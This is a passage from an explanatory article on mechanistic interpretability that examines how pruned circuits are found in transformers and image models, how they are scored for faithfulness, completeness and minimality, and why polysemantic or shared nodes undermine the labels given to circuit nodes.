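# Pruned circuits as explanations of neural networks: polysemantic features, redundancy and lost computation

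## How a circuit is pruned out of a model, and what is inferred from it

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs by inspecting and altering its internal activations and weights. Most studies take one behaviour at a time. Researchers choose something a language model does reliably, such as closing a string in code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and search for the parts of the network responsible. One way to find them is to disable nearly all of the network while preserving the behaviour. The small set of parts and connections that remains, and can still do the task, is a pruned circuit. Papers often offer such a circuit as an explanation of how the whole network does the task.

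Engineers have pruned networks since the late 1980s for a different reason, to save memory and computing time. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this aim from that of finding a circuit. A pruned circuit is supposed to reflect the parts that the full model (the trained network before any removal) uses for the task, whereas a compressed network only has to be accurate and use little memory and computing time. A pruned circuit generally runs more slowly than the full model.

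### The model as a graph

The networks in question are mostly transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. This vector is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer then adds to it twice:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer. Attn is the layer's attention block, a group of attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between positions by computing how much weight the current position should give to each earlier one, then copying over a weighted mixture of information from those positions. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function,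 and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Each of the numbers in the middle is a neuron.

Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the token encoding plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The survey leaves out the normalisation steps between layers, which one can mostly absorb into the neighbouring weights. Because the stream is a sum, a head in the ninth layer can read directly what a head in the second layer wrote. A researcher can also change one contribution to the sum and leave the others alone, which makes pruning by parts possible.

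This gives a graph whose nodes are units that researchers can keep or remove, and whose edges carry one node's output to another. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, Conmy and colleagues worked with about 32,000 edges among heads and MLPs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, treated each head at each token position as a separate node. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, used individual neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream, so that each edge is one nonzero weight. Other studies use dictionary features, which are directions in activation space that a separately trained network has learned, each meant to represent one concept.

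A circuit's reported size counts only the components that were candidates for removal, and those components can be large. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, and each head in GPT-2 small contains nearly 200,000 weights. They also left all the MLPs running and did not count them. For most MLP layers, knocking out that layer alone did little harm, but knocking out every MLP after the first layer left the model unable to do the task.

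Researchers then want to say what each node represents. A monosemantic node responds to one concept. A polysemantic node responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, and Barez and colleagues add a causal condition that changing its activation must also shift the model's behaviour with respect to each of them. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network uses overlapping patterns of activation to represent more concepts than it has nodes. A space of d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore give each concept its own direction, with a little interference between concepts. Each neuron is one axis of that space, and several concept directions then have a component along it. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite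 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for every concept.

### Switching a node off

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification, now a standard test case. A prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary". The model assigns a score, or logit, to every possible next token, and the metric is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The task distribution is the set of sentences on which researchers find and score a circuit.

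To ablate a node means to replace its activation with a value that carries no information about the input. The crudest replacement is zero. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary. Later nodes may depend on the node's average output as a constant offset, and setting the activation to zero removes that offset along with the information. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

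Mean ablation replaces a node's activation with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set and keeps information that is constant. Wang and colleagues could not average over their own task sentences, because all of them repeat a name. The average would have kept the fact that a name is repeated, which is a large part of the solution. They instead used sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, and averaged within each template to preserve grammatical information. Gao and colleagues averaged over the model's whole pretraining data, which preserves much less.

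Resampling ablation, also known as an interchange intervention, replaces a node's activation with its value on a different input. Conmy and colleagues prefer it because, as Chan and colleagues argue, zeros and averages both push the model into states it would never reach on real text. But resampling removes only the information that differs between the two inputs. Gao and colleagues give an example from Python code, where the model has to tell whether a variable holds a set or a string. The paired prompts create the variable differently but give it the same name. Swapping the nodes that carry the name therefore changes nothing, and the method misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the prompt. Gao and colleagues found that paired swaps were easier to score well on than mean ablation but produced less satisfying circuits. When they allowed replacements from anywhere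 in the pretraining data, the test became much harder than mean ablation.

The choice of replacement activations can determine whether pruning finds the right parts. Conmy and colleagues tested their method on two tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from programs, so the correct circuit in each was known. The method did poorly on both with resampled activations but recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

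### Damaging a clean run, repairing a damaged one

Most experiments of this kind involve three runs of the model. The clean run uses the original prompt. The corrupted run uses an altered prompt that lacks the information needed to solve the task, such as one with three unrelated names. In the patched run, researchers copy an activation from one of these runs into the other and let the rest of the computation proceed.

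Researchers can patch activations in two directions. Noising starts from the clean run and inserts a corrupted activation. If the answer gets worse, the model needed that node. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores a clean activation. If the right answer returns, the node's clean activation was enough to restore it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes noising as a test of necessity and denoising as a test of sufficiency.

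Most pruning methods work by noising, which can give a different result from denoising for the same node. Suppose a late node does its job if either of two earlier nodes supplies a signal. Noising one earlier node has no effect, because the other still supplies the signal, while denoising either one restores the output. If the late node instead needs both signals, noising either earlier node breaks the output, and denoising only one doesn't restore it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the first arrangement an OR gate and the second an AND gate. They argue that noising fully recovers AND gates but not OR gates, and that denoising does the reverse.

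To score a pruned circuit, researchers keep its nodes and edges clean and corrupt its complement, which is everything else in the model. This procedure is noising, but if the output survives, the result shows only that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, not that the model needs it. Chen and colleagues define a denoising objective for finding the smallest set of edges that, when left corrupted, keeps the output as wrong as in the corrupted run even after researchers restore everything else. The model needs the edges in such a set to produce the behaviour.

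### Greedy removal

No one can try every subgraph of a graph with 32,000 edges, so pruning methods take shortcuts, and Chen and colleagues sort them into greedy search, linear estimation and learned masks. The best-known greedy method is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), by Conmy and colleagues. It measures damage by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, a number that is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. Write G for the full model's graph and H for the graph as pruned so far. H starts out equal to G. The algorithm visits the nodes in order from the output back to the input, and at each node it goes through the incoming edges. For every edge it substitutes the corrupted value, runs the model, and computes

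D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H).

If the increase is below a threshold τ that the researcher sets, the algorithm permanently deletes the edge. Otherwise it keeps the edge. The edges that remain at the end form the circuit.

On a task where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17, ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the edges covered all five types of component in their circuit. This is a strong result, but Conmy and colleagues warn that handmade circuits are an imperfect standard, because the people who made them probably included some unnecessary edges and missed others.

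The threshold τ limits the harm from each deletion, but the total can be much larger, since ten thousand deletions that each do just under τ of harm can add up to nearly ten thousand times τ. The algorithm never returns to an edge after deciding whether to keep it, so the order of visits can affect which edges survive, as it did in one of the experiments. The metric also affects which heads ACDC recovers. Some heads in GPT-2 small make the correct name less likely, and when Conmy and colleagues scored circuits by logit difference, ACDC could not recover these heads because deleting one improves the score. With the divergence as the metric, ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds.

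### Gradient estimates

ACDC needs a separate forward pass for every edge it tests. Attribution patching avoids this by estimating all the effects at once. For an edge that carries activation h, the estimated importance is

(∂M/∂h) · (h on the clean input − h on the corrupted input),

where M is the metric and ∂M/∂h is its gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to a small change in h. Two forward passes supply the activations and one backward pass supplies every gradient, so the cost no longer grows with the number of edges tested. Researchers then average the scores over the task distribution and keep the edges with the largest ones.

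The formula is a linear approximation from one point, so it fails where the true response is not linear. For example, a metric might rise with h up to h = 1 and stay flat above that. If h is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, the swap lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but the gradient at h = 3 is zero, so the estimated importance is also zero. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) instead averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In this example, the average gradient between 0 and 3 is one third, which multiplied by 3 gives the correct effect of 1. On MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, a version of EAP-IG had the best average performance, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues. EAP-IG still scores each edge separately, and Barez and colleagues note that such scores can miss effects that arise from edges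 acting together.

### Learned masks

The remaining family of methods treats pruning as a training problem. Each node gets a gate that is either open or shut, and gradient descent optimizes all the gates together while the model's weights stay fixed. Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced a version called Subnetwork Probing in 2021 to find parts of a model that carry linguistic information, and Conmy and colleagues adapted it to circuits. The algorithm of Gao and colleagues, described next, is a recent example with fine-grained nodes.

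1. Give each node i a number m, limited to the range from −1 to 1. In the default settings these numbers start slightly above zero, so that practically every gate is open at first.
2. Compute the gate as g = step(m), which is 1 if m is positive and 0 otherwise.
3. Run the model on a batch of task prompts. Where g = 1 the node keeps its activation x. Where g = 0 the node is stuck at its mean x̄ over the pretraining data. In one expression, the node passes on x̄ + g(x − x̄). The same gate applies at every token position and on every prompt.
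4. Compute the objective: task loss + λ × (number of kept nodes). The task loss is the cross-entropy on the right completion, and λ is a small weight, 0.0001 before tuning.
5. Work out how each m should change. The step function is flat everywhere except at its jump, so its true gradient is zero and training would go nowhere. The algorithm therefore uses a surrogate in the backward pass, the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve (a sigmoid). The slope is steepest near m = 0, so gates that are close to flipping receive the largest updates.
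6. Adjust every m a little and repeat from step 2.
7. After training, search for the number of nodes that exactly reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right completion.

Learning a mask is closely related to attribution patching. The gradient of the task loss with respect to a gate is the gradient with respect to the node's activation multiplied by x − x̄, which is the attribution score with the mean as the corrupted value. Mask learning recomputes this score at every step on the model as pruned so far, whereas attribution patching computes it once on the intact model. Gao and colleagues found far smaller circuits with learned masks than by picking the nodes with the highest attribution, at every target loss they tried. Recomputing the score probably accounts for much of this advantage.

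Deleting a node removes a penalty of λ from the objective. If the deletion raises the task loss by less than λ, the objective improves, so the node should be pruned, whatever it was doing in the full model.

Gao and colleagues found that pruned models often give badly calibrated probabilities, so they fit a scale and a shift to the final logits before scoring, though they are unsure whether this is principled in general. They retune the settings for each pair of model and task, which takes 256 pruning runs. Some nodes with almost no effect remain after pruning, and the researchers removed these by hand from the circuits they interpreted. Barez and colleagues say that mask methods usually find sparser circuits than the alternatives do, but involve randomness and depend on settings such as the learning rate.

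As a control, Conmy and colleagues ran the pruning methods on reset networks, which lack the trained model's ability to do the task. All the methods matched their target better on the trained network, but Subnetwork Probing with zero ablation, and to some extent with resampling, also made progress on the reset network. This suggests that a flexible enough search over subgraphs can produce some of the desired output from a network that never learned to compute it.

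### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three standards that a circuit should meet, and later papers mostly use these or variants of them. Let M now be the full model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average of the metric over the task distribution when only C is intact. M∖K and C∖K are the model and the circuit with the set of nodes K ablated.

Faithfulness asks that the circuit perform about as well as the model:

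|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

For the indirect-object circuit, the gap was 0.46 against a full score of 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. F is averaged over sentences before the circuit is compared with the model, so a circuit that scores higher than the model on some sentences and lower on others can match it overall without matching it on any single sentence. ACDC computes a divergence for each input before averaging, so these errors cannot cancel. Chen and colleagues report both the divergence and plain task accuracy, since the divergence is also affected by changes in the probability of words unrelated to the task.

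A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on which edges the researcher leaves active. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two ways of scoring circuits that ACDC had found in the Pythia language models. Edge-level scoring keeps only the edges that the algorithm selected. Source-level scoring, which they say most studies use, keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one selected edge. Source-level scoring raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points, but it tests a larger circuit than the one the algorithm found.

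Completeness is the most demanding of the three standards. It asks that circuit and model react alike to further damage:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small for every subset K of C.

Faithfulness is the special case of completeness in which K is empty. Wang and colleagues explain why faithfulness alone is not enough with a model that runs two identical routes side by side and succeeds if either one does. A circuit consisting of one route is perfectly faithful. But if K is that route, removing it leaves nothing of the circuit, while the model still succeeds using the other route. The gap between the two scores shows that the circuit left out a route.

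Completeness is hard to test because it must hold for every subset of the circuit. A circuit with |C| nodes has 2^|C| subsets, and testing each one requires running two ablated models over the data. This is feasible for 12 nodes, which have 4,096 subsets, but 26 heads have about 67 million. Wang and colleagues therefore tested only ten random subsets, whole groups of heads with the same role, and ten subsets built by a greedy search that added nodes one at a time to make the gap as wide as possible. Their circuit looked complete on the random subsets and the groups, but the greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. A few random samples are thus weak evidence for completeness, because damaging subsets can be rare enough for random draws to miss.

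Chen and colleagues cite this unreliability as a reason for a simpler test, which several other groups also use. They ablate the entire circuit in the full model, in a single test, and check that performance collapses. Gao and colleagues find that ablating their circuits in this way makes the task loss much worse. In Wang and colleagues' terms, this tests only one subset, K = C. It shows that the model needs something in the circuit, which is a much weaker result than completeness. For example, a model might compute a signal at node A and pass it on through either of two nodes, B and B′. The circuit made up of A and B is faithful. It also passes the ablation test, because removing A and B stops the signal from reaching B′ and ruins the model's performance. But the circuit is incomplete because it omits B′. Only testing the subset that contains just B would reveal this, because removing B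 breaks the circuit but leaves the model unharmed.

Minimality guards against passengers. For every node v in C there should be some set K of other nodes in C such that

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

A node v passes if there is at least one set K of other nodes for which removing v as well as K causes a large change in the score. The test includes K because nodes can back each other up. If two nodes can cover for each other, removing one changes the score only once the other is gone. Every node of the indirect-object circuit passed, but a change counted as "large" if it was at least 1% of the model's original score, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

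Researchers can establish minimality by finding one suitable K for each node. Completeness has to hold for every K, so a single bad subset refutes it, and researchers cannot feasibly test enough subsets to prove it. The minimality formula compares the circuit only with smaller versions of itself, not with the full model, so a circuit can be minimal without resembling what the model does. The term is easy to confuse with "minimal circuit" meaning the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss, which researchers search for by learning a mask.

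### From a circuit to an explanation

Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour. Suppose that a circuit does better than that and reproduces the behaviour almost perfectly. To get from there to an explanation of the full model takes further steps, which papers do not always spell out. Written in full, the argument starts from the finding that the circuit reproduces the behaviour on the task distribution, and then adds four premises:

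1. The nodes of the circuit mean what researchers have labelled them as meaning.
2. The parts that pruning removed did no work in the behaviour.
3. The kept nodes do the same job in the full model as they do in the pruned circuit.
4. No different circuit does as well.

Therefore the circuit explains how the full model produces the behaviour.

The pruning objective enforces none of the four premises. It combines a measure of output on the task distribution with a penalty on size, which the method may apply through a threshold, a cut-off in a ranking or the weight λ. People label the nodes afterwards by looking at what activates them, and a node that responds to five unrelated things incurs the same penalty λ as a node that responds to one. The penalty removes working parts as readily as idle ones if the output can be preserved without them. No term in the objective compares the circuit's internal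 computation with the model's. Pruned nodes are replaced by fixed values or values taken from other inputs, and the remaining nodes may use these to produce the right output in a way that they do not in the full model.

Each run of a pruning method returns one circuit, without indicating how many others would have scored the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that researchers still tend to speak of "the IOI circuit" (IOI is the indirect object identification task), as if a model had exactly one circuit for each task.

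## Why polysemantic nodes remain in a minimal circuit

The first premise of that argument is that the nodes of a circuit mean what researchers have labelled them as meaning. Pruning doesn't guarantee this, even when a task has only a few steps and each of the dozen surviving nodes seems to have a single job. A neuron that survives pruning keeps its weights, so it still responds to any other concepts it responded to before. The pruning objective doesn't exclude such neurons because it evaluates each node only on the task distribution and counts the nodes in the circuit rather than the concepts each one responds to.

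### A neuron with two meanings

Suppose that a model trained on Python code contains a neuron with the activation

C = ReLU(u + v),

where ReLU is a common nonlinear function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The input u is 1 at the end of a line that begins with "while", and 0 everywhere else. The input v is 1 just after a key in a dictionary (Python's format for a list of named entries), and 0 everywhere else. Python requires a colon in both places. Suppose also that u and v are never 1 at the same time, and that in ordinary code u is 1 at 1% of token positions and v at 4%.

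In the first task, the model must put a colon after "while True" and a new line after "return True". None of the prompts contains a dictionary, so v is always 0 and C = ReLU(u) = u. C is 1 on every "while" prompt and 0 on every "return" prompt. A researcher who looked at these activations would label C a detector of "while" lines and find no exceptions. In ordinary code, though, four out of five activations of C come from dictionary keys.

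The mistake doesn't show up in the pruning objective, because the task loss is computed on the same prompts. Suppose the model also has a neuron A = ReLU(u), which responds only to "while" lines. On this task A and C have identical activations, and each adds λ to the objective. A circuit with A and a circuit with C therefore have nearly the same objective value, and which neuron survives may depend on the gates' random starting values.

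A diagram of the circuit can then hide the second meaning completely. In the method of Gao and colleagues, the channel through which the neuron reads v is a separate node. Since v never varies on this task, pruning removes that node and fixes its value at the mean, 0.04. The neuron in the circuit then computes ReLU(u + 0.04), and the diagram shows it with one input, although the full model still has the connection from v.

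In a modified version of the task, the prompts include both "while" lines and dictionary keys, along with places where no colon belongs. The model should now predict a colon when either u or v is active. Suppose it has the neurons A = ReLU(u), B = ReLU(v) and C = ReLU(u + v), all with the same effect on the logit of the colon. Because u and v are never negative, A + B equals C on every input. A circuit with A and B therefore predicts colons exactly as well as a circuit with C alone, but A and B add a penalty of 2λ, or 0.0002 at the default setting, while C adds 0.0001. The smallest circuit contains the polysemantic neuron C, even though the monosemantic neurons A and B have the same combined effect. The circuit with C would have the lower total loss even if its task loss were higher, as long as the difference stayed below 0.0001.

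A penalty on edges would give the same result, because A and B together need four edges (one in and one out each), while C needs three (two in and one out).

Pruning does reject C when confusing the two concepts leads to the wrong output. Suppose the correct output is a colon for u and a new line for v. C has the same activation in both cases, so a circuit that relied on it could do no better than even odds between the two outputs. Its loss would be about 0.69, far above the usual target of 0.15, and pruning would keep A and B instead. The objective therefore penalizes a mixed node only if the task prompts include both concepts and require different outputs for them.

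C could be considered monosemantic in the colon task, since it simply means that a colon comes next. Gao and colleagues describe a real channel of this kind, which was strongly negative throughout lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which end in a colon. Whether it represents one concept or three depends on how the rest of the model uses it. One label is enough if later nodes use the channel only to predict colons, but it would leave out part of the channel's role if another node also used it to predict how far the next line is indented. Pruning on a colon task would have removed that other node, so the circuit alone can't show which is the case.

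### Training a model with few connections

Gao and colleagues tried to make the model less tangled before pruning it by training weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all the weights are zero. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, and each neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and kept fewer weights over the first half of training, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero at each location.

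A neuron with few connections can use only a few channels, which should make the model less likely to spread one concept over many channels or use more neurons for it than necessary. This doesn't directly stop two concepts from sharing a neuron. In the toy example, C uses three nonzero weights where A and B use four, so a tight limit on nonzero weights could even favour the mixed neuron. A wider model leaves more room for separate neurons, and the researchers could increase the width while holding the number of nonzero weights constant.

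Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 residual channels, and all were trained on Python code generated by other OpenAI models. The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. In a third, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

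At a target loss of 0.15, pruned circuits in the sparse models had, on average across the tasks, about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models with the same pretraining loss (the average error in predicting general code). The gap was similar at other target losses. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights lowered its pretraining loss and made its circuits smaller. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of comparable ability.

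Gao and colleagues say circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. They therefore worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple, so the results probably show the method near its best.

The circuit that closes strings is the cleanest, with 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it raises the logit of the matching mark. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes these connections as sufficient and necessary for the task, but states that large parts of the models' computation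 remain uninterpreted.

The circuit's four main components are the two neurons, the attention channel that locates the mark, and the attention channel that carries its type. In the full model they have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses 9. The other 32 resemble the connection from v in the toy example. Some may bring in signals that are absent from the task, and others may carry a node's output to parts of the model that do something else. Because 32 edges are few enough to inspect, the researchers are optimistic that one could understand this circuit without any task-specific data.

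The bracket circuit is much harder to isolate. One attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens and writes the result to a channel, where a larger value means deeper nesting. A second head switches on only when that value is high enough, which leads the model to predict two closing brackets. The simplified drawing of this mechanism has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its 6 channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers also left 59 more nodes, which have another 1,217 edges, out of their description, partly because one later layer repeats an earlier signal.

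| Circuit | Nodes counted | Edges to the rest of the model | Edges per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 4 | 41 | about 10 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 | 100 | about 14 |
| Counting brackets, main channels | 6 | 283 | about 47 |
| Counting brackets, nodes left out | 59 | 1,217 | about 21 |

Gao and colleagues think the variable circuit may be difficult to understand without task-specific data, and that the bracket circuit would likely be difficult to trace without it. Each edge that a task-specific circuit leaves out is a possible second use for a node whose label comes from one task. Counting these edges indicates how many of a node's connections the circuit omits, but it can't establish that the node is polysemantic, because many other nodes may use the output of a monosemantic node.

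### The same nodes on other text

The direct way to test a label is to look at the node's activations on text from outside the task. Gao and colleagues did this for nodes in the string circuit, using their whole pretraining distribution, and found that some but not all were exactly monosemantic. Their example is a channel that is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and near zero elsewhere. They say they picked it because it was unusually clean. They don't report what proportion of nodes pass, so the result shows that labels in a pruned circuit can hold outside the task, but not how often they do.

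The main channel in the bracket circuit encodes nesting depth on the task prompts, but it computes the average number of open brackets per token. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens and only 0.05 over forty. The researchers therefore predicted that a long enough nested list would push the signal below the threshold, and that stray open brackets in an earlier code comment would push it up. Both tricks fooled the model, and the first also worked on the model before pruning and on dense models of similar ability. The label "nesting depth" thus fitted the task distribution but failed outside it. The researchers could correct the label because they had worked out how the channel got its value. Activations on the task prompts alone would not have revealed the error.

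A label that names only the concept that turns a node on also fails to explain why the strength of the node's activation varies. Gao and colleagues tested how much this matters by forcing every node in a circuit to take one of just two values and measuring the task loss. The circuits could still do many of the tasks. At a fixed total size, models with more nonzero weights generally did better on this test but had larger circuits. The results were very noisy, but they suggest that using fewer nonzero weights to shrink circuits can make individual nodes harder to describe.

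The researchers acknowledge that in their more complex tasks, concepts are often still spread across several nodes that also do other work, though much less than in dense models. These nodes are harder to label than the toy neuron. If a concept is spread over three nodes, pruning has to keep all three to preserve it, even though none of them represents only that concept.

They offer two possible causes. One is that a little superposition across small groups of nodes may be fundamentally advantageous to a model. The weight that C saves in the toy example is a simple example. The other is that their models are too narrow, with thousands of nodes at a location where sparse autoencoder dictionaries have millions. If width is the problem, mixed nodes should disappear as models get wider, but if superposition is useful in itself, some should remain at any width. We can't decide between these causes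 from the finding that wider models have smaller circuits, because the size of a circuit doesn't measure what its nodes mean.

### Whether smaller circuits come with clearer neurons

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but not Simpler*, examined both quantities in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The main model, DeiT-III, sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Zhang removed weights from the trained model rather than training a sparse one from the start. The weights removed were those with the smallest product of weight size and typical input, and the remaining weights were trained for two more passes over the data to recover accuracy. Zhang then used learned masks, much like those described earlier, to find a circuit for each of 100 classes.

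According to the abstract, circuits in the sparse models had about 2.5 times fewer edges. In the first analysis, the dense model's circuits used 32.4% of its edges on average, and the figure fell to 12.9% when 70% of the weights were removed. But the sparse model had only 30% of the weights left, so its circuits used about 43% of them. They also used more of the nodes, 41.6% compared with 29.0% in the dense model.

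A revised analysis compared circuits that matched their own full model's decisions equally well. It also shuffled the training images, because Zhang found that training the masks on images sorted by class had inflated the difference in size. Most of the difference in node count then disappeared. Circuits in dense models contained about 15% of the nodes, and circuits in models with 70% or 90% of the weights removed contained 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more. The sparse models' circuits also contained a larger share of the surviving weights, by 0.9 to 2.0 points. They had fewer edges only because Zhang had removed weights throughout the model.

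Pruning did not make the neurons clearer either. One measure, discriminability, is the chance that a neuron is more active on an image of a given class than on an image of another class. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. It was 0.853 in the last block of the dense model and 0.791 after Zhang removed 70% of the weights and retrained the model on the image labels. The retraining caused the drop, since a dense model retrained the same way scored 0.773. Removing weights, if anything, slightly offset the drop, but in a second vision model, DeiT-B, it lowered the score.

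The other main measure, label entropy, rises when a unit spreads its activity over more classes. It was 3.23 in the original dense model, equivalent to a unit responding equally to about 25 classes. It was 3.40 in the retrained dense model and 3.39 in the model with 70% of its weights removed, both equivalent to about 30 classes. When Zhang restored accuracy by training the sparse model to copy the dense model's outputs, the entropy was 3.55, or about 35 classes.

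The most direct comparison gives little evidence that the classes whose circuits shrank also gained clearer neurons. Across the 100 classes, the change in the number of circuit nodes correlated at −0.14 with the change in discriminability and +0.14 with the change in label entropy. Both correlations have the sign expected if neurons became clearer as circuits shrank, but both are weak and their 95% intervals include zero.

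These results are compatible with those of Gao and colleagues. A model that is sparse for much of its training can learn concepts in a form that suits its few connections, whereas a model pruned after training starts with concepts that are already mixed. The study's measures also treat each ImageNet class as a concept, so a unit that responded only to fur would count as mixed because many animal classes have fur. Zhang acknowledges that these measures are proxies. The study still undermines the inference that fewer edges mean more meaningful nodes, since the edge count fell without the neurons reliably becoming less mixed.

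### Nodes that recur in every task

A label can also fail because the node does the same thing for many different tasks. If a head appears in the circuits for addition and five unrelated tasks, a label that mentions only addition describes at most part of its role. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how common this is in five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and two sets of school science questions.

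The experiment scored every node on each of 1,000 prompts per task. Each prompt's circuit was the top 10% of nodes, and the task's circuit was the set of nodes that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. This procedure was repeated for two types of node, first whole attention heads and MLP blocks, then individual MLP neurons. The two scoring methods were EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves the total attribution from one layer to the next.

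Consistency is the extent to which different prompts of one task use the same nodes. Li and Subramani measure it by reuse, the average share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the extent to which a task depends more on its own circuit than on other tasks' circuits. To measure it, they set the activations of the task's own circuit to zero and record the fall in accuracy, then subtract the average fall on the same task when they zero each of the other five tasks' circuits instead. If a task loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 59 points without another task's circuit, the specificity gap is 1 point.

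| Nodes | Median reuse, EAP-IG | Median reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks are therefore consistent but hardly specific, while circuits made of neurons are specific but not consistent. The pattern has exceptions. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification did not change accuracy on that task. Most prompts in the Boolean logic task used the same heads and blocks, but ablating them did little more harm than ablating a random set of the same size and type.

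Superposition is one explanation for the lack of specificity. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks that use different features in the same block will share it as a node even if they have no step in common. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. A node this large is polysemantic almost by construction, and pruning that keeps or removes it whole can't separate its functions.

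But Li and Subramani also note that models may learn general-purpose operations, such as looking something up earlier in the prompt, and reuse them. A head that performs the same operation in every task could have a single meaning that is more abstract than its task-specific label. Two of the three shared attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B partly fit this description, because they attended to whichever tokens were relevant to the task. The third mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Merullo and colleagues had earlier taken a 78% overlap in heads between two tasks as evidence of a shared algorithm. Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, where a shared algorithm is much less plausible, so overlap alone is weak evidence for one.

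Ablating only the nodes exclusive to one task's circuit tests whether they are more informative than the shared nodes. For addition, this removed 95% of accuracy on the task itself and 25% on the others. For each of the other five tasks, it reduced accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. So subtracting the nodes that tasks share doesn't generally recover a task-specific mechanism.

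The low reuse of neurons across prompts creates a different problem for labels. On a typical prompt, about 96% of the neurons in the circuit appear in the circuits for fewer than half of the prompts. A description of the task's circuit therefore leaves out most of the neurons that scored highly on any particular prompt. The cut-off could explain part of this, since 10% of the neurons is at least 22,000 nodes, and small changes in score might move many near the boundary in or out. But reuse was low at every circuit size Li and Subramani tried, and a preliminary test with dictionary features in one model gave nearly the same pattern.

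Gao and colleagues stress that their circuits are global and don't vary from prompt to prompt, which follows from using a single mask for each task. But a node may matter on only some of the prompts. If half the prompts needed node A and the other half needed node B, the mask would have to keep both.

Neurons can still be used as nodes despite these difficulties. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have neglected neurons and should compare every new kind of dictionary against them. They also call for principled ways to group the neurons in a circuit, and for better automatic descriptions of both single neurons and groups. Grouping would help where several neurons together carry one concept, but it would not by itself separate the concepts inside a neuron like C.

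### Labels that hold only for the task

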